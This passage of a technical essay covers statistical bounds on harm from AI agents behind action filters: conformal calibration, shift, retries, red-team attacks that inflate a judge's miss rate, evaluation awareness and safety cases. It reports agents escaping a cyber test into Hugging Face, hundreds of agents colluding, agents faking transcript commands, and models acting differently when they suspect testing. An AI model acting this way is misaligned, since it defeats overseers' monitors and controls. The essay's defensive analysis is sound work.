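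Ordinary conformal risk control adds 1 to the number of misses to allow for the next case, while the weighted version adds the next case's weight. For a quote with a warranty, the result cannot fall below 5/(100 + 5), or 4.8%, even if the filter misses none of the calibration cases. With a 2% target, the filter must therefore block every quote with a warranty, even harmless ones. For other quotes the minimum is about 0.6%, so the filter can allow some of them.

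Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 36 for these 100 quotes. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the result as less reliable coverage, because the true error rate varies more from one calibration to another. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* handles this variation by running the weighted method at a stricter level, which gives a high-probability guarantee for the particular calibration set.

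The method assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case and its label does not. This assumption fails when a supplier raises its prices, because the same quote changes from harmless to harmful. *KMM-CP* (2026) adds the condition that deployment contains no kind of case that was impossible in calibration, since weighting the test cases cannot correct for a kind of harm that the test left out.

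The operator also has to know the weights or estimate them. If the harmful test cases came from earlier real traffic, the operator can estimate the weights by comparing old and new logs, without labeling either. This works as long as the same proposals remain harmful, because the ratio of each kind's new frequency to its old frequency among harmful proposals is then the same ratio among all proposals times a constant, which cancels out of the calculation. But people wrote most of the office agent's harmful quotes for the test, and ordinary logs don't show how the mix of written cases compares with the mix of harmful quotes that the agent will propose.

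### Experiments with a change of data

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies language models that extract information from text, answer questions or classify inputs.

Kotte had each model release an answer only if its confidence score passed a threshold, chosen to keep errors to at most 10% of released answers. Kotte set the thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, for example news articles and then social media posts, or trivia questions and then Google searches. Errors exceeded 10% of released answers in 14 of 16 such transfers. In the other two, the models released almost no answers.

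These models got between 40% and 84% of the answers wrong on the new datasets when they released everything. Even with a perfect confidence score, they would have had to withhold at least a third of the answers at a 40% error rate, and 82% at an 84% error rate, to meet the target. The office agent is in a much easier position, because only 0.1% of its proposals are harmful. The transfers also involved only two tasks, picking out names in text and answering questions, and in Kotte's main run no set-up for either task qualified for a 10% guarantee even without a change of dataset. The 14 failures therefore show that a threshold can transfer badly, but not that the shift broke a previously valid guarantee.

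Li ran a similar test on the first step of the network-security system, which sorts traffic into five categories. Six models, each trained and calibrated on one dataset, classified 2,000 cases from another. Li then swapped the datasets and repeated the test. In all 12 tests, the models' sets of plausible labels never included the correct one, although their best guesses were right up to 78% of the time.

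The models were almost certain about familiar traffic, so calibration set a very strict threshold. One model included a label only if it gave that label a probability of at least 98.8%, but on the new traffic it never gave the correct label more than 86.6%. As a result, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. Empty sets are rare when conditions have not changed, so an operator would notice this failure at once without knowing any correct labels. If the system sent every empty set to a human, people would have far too much to review, but few attacks would get through unseen.

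A shift that gives harmful proposals low risk scores would be more dangerous for an action filter, because the filter would allow them without any sign of a problem. In one of Li's 12 tests, for example, about 4% of the sets were not empty but still left out the correct label. Li advises operators to recalibrate in each new environment instead of reusing an old threshold.

### Correcting the filter during use

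Some methods adjust the filter as results come in. An adaptive threshold becomes stricter after each error and slightly looser after each correct decision. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies this idea directly to decisions, with an update that can be written as:

New strictness = old strictness + step size × (observed loss − target loss)

The loss is between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a missed harm and 0 otherwise. The main condition is that some setting is strict enough to keep the loss within the target, and a filter can meet it by blocking everything. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) restates the resulting guarantee. Let D be the distance from the starting setting to the safe one, η the step size and K the number of decisions over which the safe setting takes effect. Once there have been at least K decisions,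 then over T decisions:

Average loss ≤ target + (D/η + K)/T

This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, and it involves no probabilities. The last term is an allowance for the time the filter needs to adjust. If D/η is 5 and K is 1, the allowance is six misses in total, however long the filter runs.

Six extra misses matter little for the office agent's record edits, but they could cost $6 million for its outside commitments. With a target of 5 misses per 100,000 edits, the guarantee permits 66 misses in a year of 1.2 million edits, which would cost at most $13,200. For outside commitments, a target of 1 miss per 100,000 would permit 0.12 misses in a year of 12,000 commitments, and the six extra misses raise this to 6.12.

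*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same update to restrain a strong agent with weaker overseers. Each overseer scores the agent's candidate actions and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the default. The system multiplies this penalty by the current strictness, subtracts the result from the action's value to the agent, and picks the action with the highest total. When the strictness is high enough, it always picks the default, so the safety condition holds. The violation rates came close to their targets on a modified set of programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, and in text-based games that count ethical violations.

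Kotte also tried adaptive thresholds on the 16 transfers, and 14 again missed the target at each of seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds, because the update printed in the paper seems to move the threshold the wrong way. After errors, it lowers the confidence needed for release, which lets more answers through. The results fit that reading, since in one transfer the adaptive method withheld only 1% of the answers, and 53% of those it released were wrong. Kotte reports better results for gradual shifts, where the adaptive threshold reduced the number of set-ups with violations from 15 of 25 to 1, but these results need checking for the same reason.

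Kotte's theoretical argument is more useful. No method that releases answers can guarantee that the error rate among them stays below a target at every moment, whatever the shift, because an adversary can make the first released answer wrong, and the error rate is then 100%. Kotte presents this as a limit on methods that learn only about the answers they release, and recommends checking the withheld answers too. But the argument also applies to methods that check every answer, since past answers don't reveal whether the next one is wrong. Kotte's own method, which checks every answer, met the target in all 16 transfers by withholding almost all of them. For the office agent, no correction during use can rule out the first harmful commitment of a new kind, which may cost $1 million.

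Anytime-valid monitoring gives a more limited guarantee, that the error rate stays near or below the target at every moment with a stated probability, provided that conditions drift only a little. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) develops it for organisations such as a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check. For each of 15 possible thresholds, the method keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when an answer that the threshold would release passes the check, and shrinks when one fails. If a threshold's error rate is at or above the target throughout, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check the scores after every answer and adopt a threshold once its score is high enough.

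With a 1% target and the largest possible bet, the wealth for a single threshold reaches 20 after 299 passes in a row, the same number the fixed test requires, but one failure reduces it to zero. With a bet half that size, reaching 20 takes 595 passes in a row, but a failure only halves the wealth. Testing 15 thresholds at once takes longer because they share the 5% chance of error. Of the ten methods Khosravi and Huo compared, only theirs met its guarantee and still released answers in every setting, including 160 streams of cases deliberately arranged to be difficult.

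This method needs an automatic check that gives a verdict on every answer, including withheld ones, and it covers only the harms that the check can detect. If the check can finish before an action takes effect, the operator can use it as the filter. For the office agent's commitments, the verdict may come from a customer dispute several months later.

All of these methods fail when nobody notices the harm. The update counts an unnoticed miss as zero loss and loosens the filter slightly. If staff notice only one in ten bad record edits, the 66 misses in the earlier example could really be 660, costing $132,000 instead of $13,200. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of harm, the filter may keep loosening while that harm continues.

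### Rollouts, audits and suspension

An operator can limit the damage from an unknown shift by starting with a small rollout. Suppose the office agent drafts 50 commitments in its first month, and an expert reviews each one before it goes out. A fault that affects one commitment in ten has a 99.5% chance of appearing at least once, while a fault that affects one in a thousand has only about a 5% chance. A short rollout can catch a broken tool or a wrong price list, but it provides little evidence about a 1% miss rate on rare harms. The results may also be too favourable if the company starts with its most familiar customers.

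After the rollout, random audits of allowed actions can find misses that nobody would otherwise notice. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 randomly chosen edits out of the 100,000 the agent makes to records each month. If the filter misses 5 bad edits a month, the audit will usually find none. If a shift raises that number to 500, the audit will find about 10 on average and will almost certainly find at least one. Each miss found in a 2% sample represents about 50 misses overall, so reviewers can also use the audit to estimate the exposure that got past the filter.

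The reviewers can check more of the actions with high risk scores, as long as every action has some chance of being selected and they adjust the estimate for those chances. If they checked only suspicious actions, they would miss harmful ones that the filter allowed with high confidence. An audit also does not remove the bias from harm that the reviewers fail to recognise.

Audits are much less useful for outside commitments because harmful ones are rare. After the shift to a 10.8% miss rate, the filter misses about 0.108 harmful commitments a month. Even if experts checked every allowed commitment, they would wait about nine months on average for the first miss, and that miss could have cost $1 million by the time they found it. Reviewing blocked commitments as well would help, since a harmful commitment of the new kind appears about once every five months, whether or not the filter catches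 it.

The operator can also monitor the assumptions behind the test and suspend the agent when one of them fails. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose such monitoring for systems such as an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Engineers list the assumptions behind a safety proof, for example that the vehicle's sonar measures distances accurately. Software then estimates the probability that each assumption still holds and combines the estimates. It cannot simply multiply them, because murky water can make several assumptions fail together. A failed assumption means that the proof no longer applies, not that an accident is about to happen. Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how the system should react when confidence drops.

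Some of the office agent's assumptions are easy to check. Whenever the agent's model, its tools or the judge's model changes, software can suspend outside commitments and send them to a human until someone has repeated the tests. If an update had raised the judge's miss rate on harmful quotes to 2%, rerunning the 299 harmful quotes would have a 99.8% chance of revealing at least one miss. The test would not reveal a change in what the agent proposes, because the quotes stay the same.

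The bound can include an allowance for shifts that are not noticed immediately. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the miss rate for commitments jumps from 1% to 10.8%, and the company takes five months on average to notice and suspend the agent. Over the long run, the agent spends at most about 10% of its time operating at the higher miss rate. This adds at most $9,800 a month to the original $10,000 bound, and noticing twice as fast would halve the addition. But the company would have to experience several such shifts before it could estimate either the 2% or the five months from its own records.

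## When the agent or an attacker responds to the filter

A filter can change how an agent behaves. When it blocks one of the hypothetical office agent's quotes, the agent may reword the quote, offer something else or look for another way to send it. A test on fixed cases can't measure these responses, because each case ends with the filter's decision. In a closed loop, where each decision affects what the agent proposes next, the share of harm that gets through can be much higher than the miss rate from the test.

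### Retries

Suppose the filter misses 1% of harmful quotes and the agent tries again after every block. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If the agent keeps resubmitting the same quote and the filter always gives it the same verdict, the chance stays at 1% however often the agent tries.

Most real cases probably fall between these two. In the earlier example, a judge always caught 98% of harmful quotes and had a 50% chance of missing each of the difficult remaining 2%. If that chance is independent on each attempt, retries soon get all the difficult quotes through but none of the rest.

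| Attempts | Independent 1% chance each time | 2% of quotes difficult | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A test that runs the filter once on each case gives 1% in all three columns. Running it several times on each case would distinguish the last column from the other two, but the operator would also need to test reworded versions, since an agent seldom repeats itself exactly. Rewording can increase the risk if the filter's output includes the reasons for a rejection. If the first version of a harmful quote has a 1% chance of getting through and each rewritten version has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 37.6%.

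The bound on expected loss still holds when the agent retries, if the operator measures exposure with the filter running. With independent attempts and a limit of ten, one harmful quote leads to 9.56 harmful proposals on average. Multiplying by the 1% miss rate gives 9.56%, the same chance as before, and a bound for outside commitments of about $95,600 a month. An operator who counted harmful proposals in logs from before the filter was installed would find only one a month and calculate a bound of $10,000.

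Limiting retries lowers the bound, to about $30,000 if a human takes over after three attempts. The agent may also make fewer harmful proposals if it knows the rules in advance. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which studies rules that software can enforce, suggests leaving some of them in the agent's instructions so that it can choose a permitted action the first time. The paper adds that researchers have paid little attention to the choice between telling the agent a rule and letting it run into an error.

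### Same test results, different outcomes

Ray proves that records of the agent running without a filter, even combined with the filter's scores on fixed cases, are not enough in general to predict how the agent and filter will behave in a closed loop. The proof constructs two systems that produce the same records and scores but behave differently once the filter starts blocking.

Each system takes two steps, and the filter gives every proposal the same score, so it cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones.

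1. In both systems, the first proposal is harmful with probability q.
2. If the filter allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless in both systems.
3. If the filter blocks the first proposal, the second is harmless in system A, but harmful with probability p in system B.

Without a filter, nothing blocks the first proposal, so the records of the two systems match. To prevent all harm, the filter must block the first proposal in both systems. It can then allow the second in system A but must block it in system B. This filter blocks an average of 1 − q harmless proposals per episode in system A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in system B. With q = 10% and p = 50%, the averages are 0.9 and 1.4.

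In the same construction, systems A and B can have different expected losses. If the operator blocks the first proposal and allows the second, no episode in system A causes harm, but half of those in system B do. More data from unfiltered runs would not reveal this difference, because it appears only after a block.

This result is about what the data can establish, and it doesn't mean that real agents usually behave like system B. Ray's method of limiting the miss rate at each step remains valid under some kinds of feedback. It counts every step as potentially harmful, so it still holds if an agent proposes harm more often after a block. It fails if blocking leads to harmful proposals of a different kind from those in the calibration set, or to more steps than the calculation assumed.

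### What a model of the response adds

If the operator knows how the agent responds to each decision, a computer can calculate the best filter policy. Ray proves this for systems with a finite number of steps and possible states. The calculation requires the probability of each next state after an allowed proposal and after a blocked one. A linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, then finds the smallest average number of harmless proposals the filter must block to keep the risk of harm below a target.

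In Ray's small example, the first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time and a low score otherwise. It is harmful 80% of the time when the score is high and 20% of the time when the score is low. Allowing the first proposal ends the episode, while blocking it produces a second proposal. The second always gets the same low score, but it is harmful 60% of the time if the first scored high and 2% of the time if the first scored low.

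A filter that blocks only high-scoring proposals allows a harmful first proposal in 12% of episodes, and a test on first proposals would count only these. In another 24% of episodes, the filter blocks a high-scoring first proposal and then allows a harmful second one. In total, 36% of episodes end in harm, compared with 44% without a filter.

The table shows the lowest average number of harmless proposals blocked per episode when at most 5% of episodes may end in harm. In each case, the operator can choose at random between policies at the start of each episode.

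| What the filter uses | Harmless proposals blocked |
|---|---|
| A fixed score threshold | 1.137 |
| The current score and step number | 0.863 |
| The full history, including the blocked proposal | 0.551 |

A filter with memory does better because it can treat a retry after a suspicious proposal differently from a retry after an ordinary one. The office agent's operator could do this without a full model, for example by sending every retry to a human if the original quote had a high risk score.

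The exact figures depend on the invented probabilities in Ray's example. An operator would have to estimate the real probabilities from runs in which the filter blocks proposals, and a new version of the agent could respond differently to being blocked.

### Reruns with the filter switched on

Ray's experiment on an agent under attack used tasks from AgentDojo and an agent with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Ray tested the strict filter described earlier, which used a 3B judge, and a second filter with a 7B judge and a looser threshold. When a filter flagged a tool call, it dropped the call and the agent carried on. Each column of the table covers 949 episodes.

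| | No filter | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The 3B judge's result is too large to attribute to chance, but the 7B judge's could be due to chance. The totals also combine very different tasks. In 560 of the episodes, the agent worked with tools such as email and a calendar, and no attack succeeded even without a filter. The 3B judge still blocked 85% of the calls in those episodes and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the other 389 episodes, the same judge reduced the share of successful attacks from 11.6% to 1.0%.

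Ray then repeated those 389 episodes and compared the outcomes pair by pair. Without a filter, 38 attacks succeeded. With the 3B judge, 4 of these still succeeded, and 5 attacks that had failed without the filter now succeeded. Counting only the attacks that succeeded without a filter would miss 5 of the 9 that succeeded with the 3B judge. For the 7B judge, 29 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 22 only with it.

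Some of the attacks that succeeded only with a filter could reflect ordinary variation between runs, although Ray regards them as proof that blocking redirected the agent. The unfiltered agent fell to 45 attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second, on the same tasks and attacks. Comparing a second set of unfiltered runs with the first, pair by pair, would show how many new attacks succeed without any filter.

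Doing well on fixed cases did not guarantee that a judge would work well as a filter on a running agent either. In Ray's static test, no judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B. But when Ray used it as the filter at three high thresholds, it did not significantly reduce successful attacks on either of the two task groups tested. On the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144. A lower threshold might have worked better.

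These reruns do not give a miss rate per action, because AgentDojo records whether an attack succeeded in an episode, not which calls were harmful. But an operator can put the episode rate directly into a bound:

Expected loss ≤ number of episodes × share of episodes with harm × most that one episode can cost

This calculation accounts for retries and redirected attacks without modeling either. Its main disadvantage is that the rate applies only to the combination of agent, filter and attacks in the test. The 4 successes in 949 episodes are weak evidence of how often an attacker who has studied the filter would succeed.

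### How much an attacker can raise the miss rate

An attacker may be able to change what the judge reads without changing the harmful action. Suppose the office agent's judge reads a supplier's email along with a proposed payment. A fraudster who writes the email can choose wording that makes the payment look legitimate while the account and amount stay the same.

Ray gives a bound for such attacks. Let δ be the limit on the probability of harm in an episode without an attack, H the number of steps, and η the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause with changes of a permitted size, such as a set number of added words. Then:

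Probability of harm in an episode ≤ δ + H × η

At each step, the attack raises the miss rate by at most η. Over H steps, the ordinary miss rates add up to at most δ and the attack adds at most H × η, so the total is at most δ + H × η. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the filter's scoring method and threshold and adapts at each step.

The table uses a 5% limit without an attack.

| Largest increase in miss rate | Bound for 1 step | Bound for 20 steps |
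|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 5.1% | 7% |
| 1 point | 6% | 25% |
| 4.75 points | 9.75% | 100% |
| 57 points | 62% | 100% |

With 20 steps, an increase of 4.75 percentage points is enough to raise the bound to 100%, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 100%. For the office agent's outside commitments, each extra point in the miss rate adds $10,000 a month to the bound on expected loss, if harmful commitments stay at one a month.

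Measured increases in the miss rate are far above 4.75 points. Ray added the same short text to what 11 judges read and left the threshold unchanged. For eight of the judges, the miss rate on 35 harmful instructions rose by 20 to 60 points. Gemma-2-9B's rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. Results for the other three were inconclusive, though two of them, both Claude models, missed fewer harmful instructions after the change.

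Such a test can only give a lower bound on η, because η is the worst result over every permitted change to the text and a tester tries only some of them. The 3B judge's miss rate rose by 46 points in this test. In a separate test with different cases, the strongest of several wordings raised it by 85 points, from 3.7% to 88.9%. A wording that Ray did not try might have worked on the two Claude judges.

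An operator who could bound η could compensate by calibrating the filter to a stricter target. For the earlier 5% limit over 20 steps, an η of at most 0.1 percentage points would lower the target for each step from 0.25% to 0.15% and raise the minimum number of harmful cases from 399 to 666. If η could reach 0.25 percentage points, the target would fall to zero and the filter would have to block everything.

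Catching harmful actions can also cause many false alarms, because harmful actions often got the same low scores as harmless ones under the attacks in Ray's tests.

A better approach is to keep the attacker's text away from the filter, as a payment cap already does. Changes to the supplier's email can't directly affect a judge that never receives it, but the judge also loses information that might have revealed fraud. The email can still mislead the agent, which may then misdescribe the payment to the judge.

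### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can also respond to signs of testing. This does not affect a miss rate measured on fixed actions, because the agent does not run during that test. But it can distort the exposure rate, as well as any harmful cases testers collect by running the agent in a simulation.

A model that recognises a test may not act differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real use, but not whether they act on that belief, which it calls "a nascent measurement problem". It cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts. On the transcripts of agents at work, the best of nine leading models ranked a test as more likely than a real case to be a test up to 95% of the time.

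Recent models recognise tests more often, or at least mention them more often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, reports that the model voices suspicions of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 examines the model's internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of audit transcripts, the reviewers' scores indicated that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

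That 43% covers more than recognition, but it does not show whether the choices became safer or more harmful. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. An operator needs both to correct an exposure rate.

One way to measure the effect is to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line describing the task as part of a behaviour benchmark reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line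 might also have worked as a hint to behave well.

If the office agent's exposure rate fell by the same proportion in tests, the actual rate would be almost five times the operator's estimate. The bound for outside commitments would then be about $49,000 a month instead of $10,000.

In another experiment, researchers told models whether anyone might monitor their answers. Fadelli reports in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* that this cue changed how often the ten models followed a rule, by between 5 and 50 percentage points. Most of the models were fairly old. The experiment did not test whether models would notice monitoring by themselves, and it used multiple-choice dilemmas, which are very different from an agent's work with tools.

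Models can also behave worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, its coding agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points.

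OpenAI's researchers found that what the models thought the test was for mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The guess may not have caused the difference, since some test cases may have been both harder and more misleading. The researchers also note that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

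A test could therefore overestimate or underestimate the exposure rate, and the operator cannot assume that it overestimates. Logs from real use avoid most of the problem, although they contain few harmful commitments. Building simulations from real conversations only partly solves it. Infobae reports that OpenAI warns a model may still recognise a simulation if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers.

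### Whether every action reached a filter

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full abilities. The missing safeguards included auto-review, in which a second model checks tool calls that need special permissions, and classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The actions that caused the damage did not pass through either filter, so neither filter's miss rate could have bounded the damage.

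When the test environment's network controls denied one agent access to the internet, it found an indirect route through a service for installing software. Many of the agents involved had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to look for weaknesses in its surroundings.

OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the recorded runs and found, in preliminary results, that the filter would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is encouraging because blocking one essential step can stop a long attack. But the recorded agents never received a refusal from auto-review, so replaying their runs cannot show what they would have tried next.

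The record of an action can also differ from the action itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had developed a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained such substitutions, all apparently small trials. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, though it may be referring to different records. METR did not assess how well the safeguards worked, so its report is not an independent check of the auto-review result.

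If a filter reads a false record, it could approve the harmless command described there while a harmful one runs. The office agent's payment software can prevent this by accepting only an approval that names the exact account and amount, and by checking both itself just before it pays. This works only if the agent cannot alter that software or reach the bank by another route.

A limit on retries has to count attempts across all the agents that can share what they learn. In the same incident, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. When one agent found a technique that worked, others could copy it. If 700 agents each make one independent attempt against a filter with a 1% miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%, even if no agent retries.

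## Filter error rates in safety cases and insurance

Before an agent runs, someone has to decide whether the evidence about its filter is good enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the people responsible set out their reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For the hypothetical office agent, the broad claim could be that expected loss is at most $12,000 a month, and the smaller claims would be the bound's five premises.

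A safety case for one context may be wrong for another. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Yujiao Chen (2026) had groups of three agents play a game in which they had to jointly fund a target, and varied the rule for what happened when they fell short. Under a rule that eliminated the richest agent, groups running Gemini 3 Pro lost 9% of their members on average, fewer than under any of the other four rules. Under the same rule, groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 58%, more than under any other.

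### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through an argument for a chat assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards include filters on requests and answers, training to refuse, identity checks and account bans. The top claim is that the assistant poses no more than a threshold amount of expected harm. A hypothetical developer supports it in five steps:

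1. Experts choose a path to harm and write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, tries to obtain answers. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).
3. The developer plots the requests each member fulfils against the time spent, and adds the time that account bans would cost a real user. A separate red team measures the cost of bans.
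4. A model converts the extra time into expected harm.
5. The developer deploys the assistant only if the result is below the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, and the developer corrects the deployment within a month if forecast risk rises towards the threshold.

The model in the fourth step calculates:

Added expected harm = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the assistant − average chance without it)

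The printed formula for the risk without an assistant uses the success curve of the unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.

In an invented example, 50 people a year attempt the harm, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half of the people give up after 20 days and the other half after 60.

| | Success within 20 days | Success within 60 days | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
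| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | $15 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | $150 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | $30 million |

In this case, each day of useful work requires two more days of evading the safeguards, so work that previously took people 20 days takes 60. The assistant adds $15 million a year in expected losses with safeguards, compared with $135 million without them. The time needed to evade the safeguards is a better measure of this threat than a miss rate per request, because a user can try again after every refusal.

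Clymer and colleagues try to err toward overestimating risk. Their red team is more skilled than the average novice, has at least the same resources and earns large sums for getting past the safeguards. They also simulate the sudden release of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer any request. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for the one-month response.

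Some of these choices are cautious only if an expert's judgement is right. In real use, the developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours, but during the test it also repairs them after every three successful requests. Clymer and colleagues consider this conservative because experts judge that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If novices do gain from more, the test safeguards are stronger than the real ones and the test understates the risk.

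Of the 20 pieces of evidence in the final argument, seven rest at least partly on expert assessment. The experts also estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist, how often they will succeed without help and how much damage they will cause. If 100 people a year tried instead of 50, the added harm in the invented example would double to $30 million, however carefully the red team had worked. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but say an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

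### When the agent causes the harm itself

The misuse argument relies on people losing patience. An agent can easily retry, so the office agent's safety case would need an exposure rate measured with the filter running and a software-enforced limit on retries. A month is also too long a response time when a single commitment can cost $1 million. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

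Clymer and colleagues argue that the model behaves in tests as it does in use because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, and because a model with bad goals would be unlikely to advance them by helping novices. Neither reason supports the same conclusion about an agent that can itself move money or sign contracts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which pre-deployment tests were not representative. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

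### Confidence in the whole argument

Any claim in a safety case may be wrong, and the uncertainty accumulates when a conclusion depends on several claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expect to be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events.

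Two methods gave this answer. One multiplies the seven confidences, which assumes that the doubts are independent, so each component needs 0.95^(1/7), or 99.27%, for 95% overall. The other adds the doubts, so each component is allowed a seventh of 5%, or 0.71%, and needs 99.29%. Adding is valid without independence, by the union bound, so assuming independence hardly lowers the requirement. Strong positive dependence would lower it more. If all seven doubts had the same cause, 95% confidence in each component would give 95% overall, compared with 70% if the doubts were independent.

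The office agent's bound has 11 components: three exposure rates, three miss rates, three loss caps, the claim that every harmful action passes through the filter and belongs to a listed class, and the claim that test results still hold in use. For 95% confidence in the overall bound, each component needs about 99.5% confidence. Supporting the 1% miss rate on outside commitments at that level requires 528 harmful test cases without a miss, compared with 299 at 95% confidence.

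Barrett and colleagues suggest using alternative lines of argument, which could help because the claim holds if either one is sound. With 90% confidence in each of two arguments, confidence in the claim is 99% if the arguments fail independently, and about 95.4% if their failures have a correlation of 0.4.

Suppose the operator claims that expected loss from commitments is at most $50,000 a month. The operator could argue that the judge misses only 1% of harmful quotes. Alternatively, it could argue that the restricted quote form limits each loss to $50,000, so even a judge that misses everything would meet the claim. Both arguments depend on there being only one harmful quote a month. If there were ten, the expected loss would be $100,000 under the first argument and $500,000 under the second, both above the claimed limit.

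Even 95% confidence in the argument does not bound expected loss by itself. As with the shared reserve described earlier, the operator also needs a hard limit on total loss in case the argument is wrong.

A developer can also be more confident in a weaker claim. An operator might be 80% confident that the loss is at most $12,000 a month but 95% confident that it is at most $100,000. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for cars and aircraft software set how much assurance a given level of risk requires, while frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no such standards.

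Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to estimate confidence in individual claims. This is easier for others to repeat than a meeting of human experts, but the estimates can still be wrong. Kohli's nine judges are a reason for caution, because their errors overlapped so much that they counted as about two judges. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the argument, which seems more likely to expose a mistaken assumption that the developer's own staff share.

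### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In the proposal's opening, OpenAI asks for evidence-based arguments about risk but sets no numerical bound on miss rates or expected loss.

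OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases as a process by November. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. Reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An insurer could not calculate an expected loss from such a review, though it may be a sensible basis for deciding whether to deploy the model.

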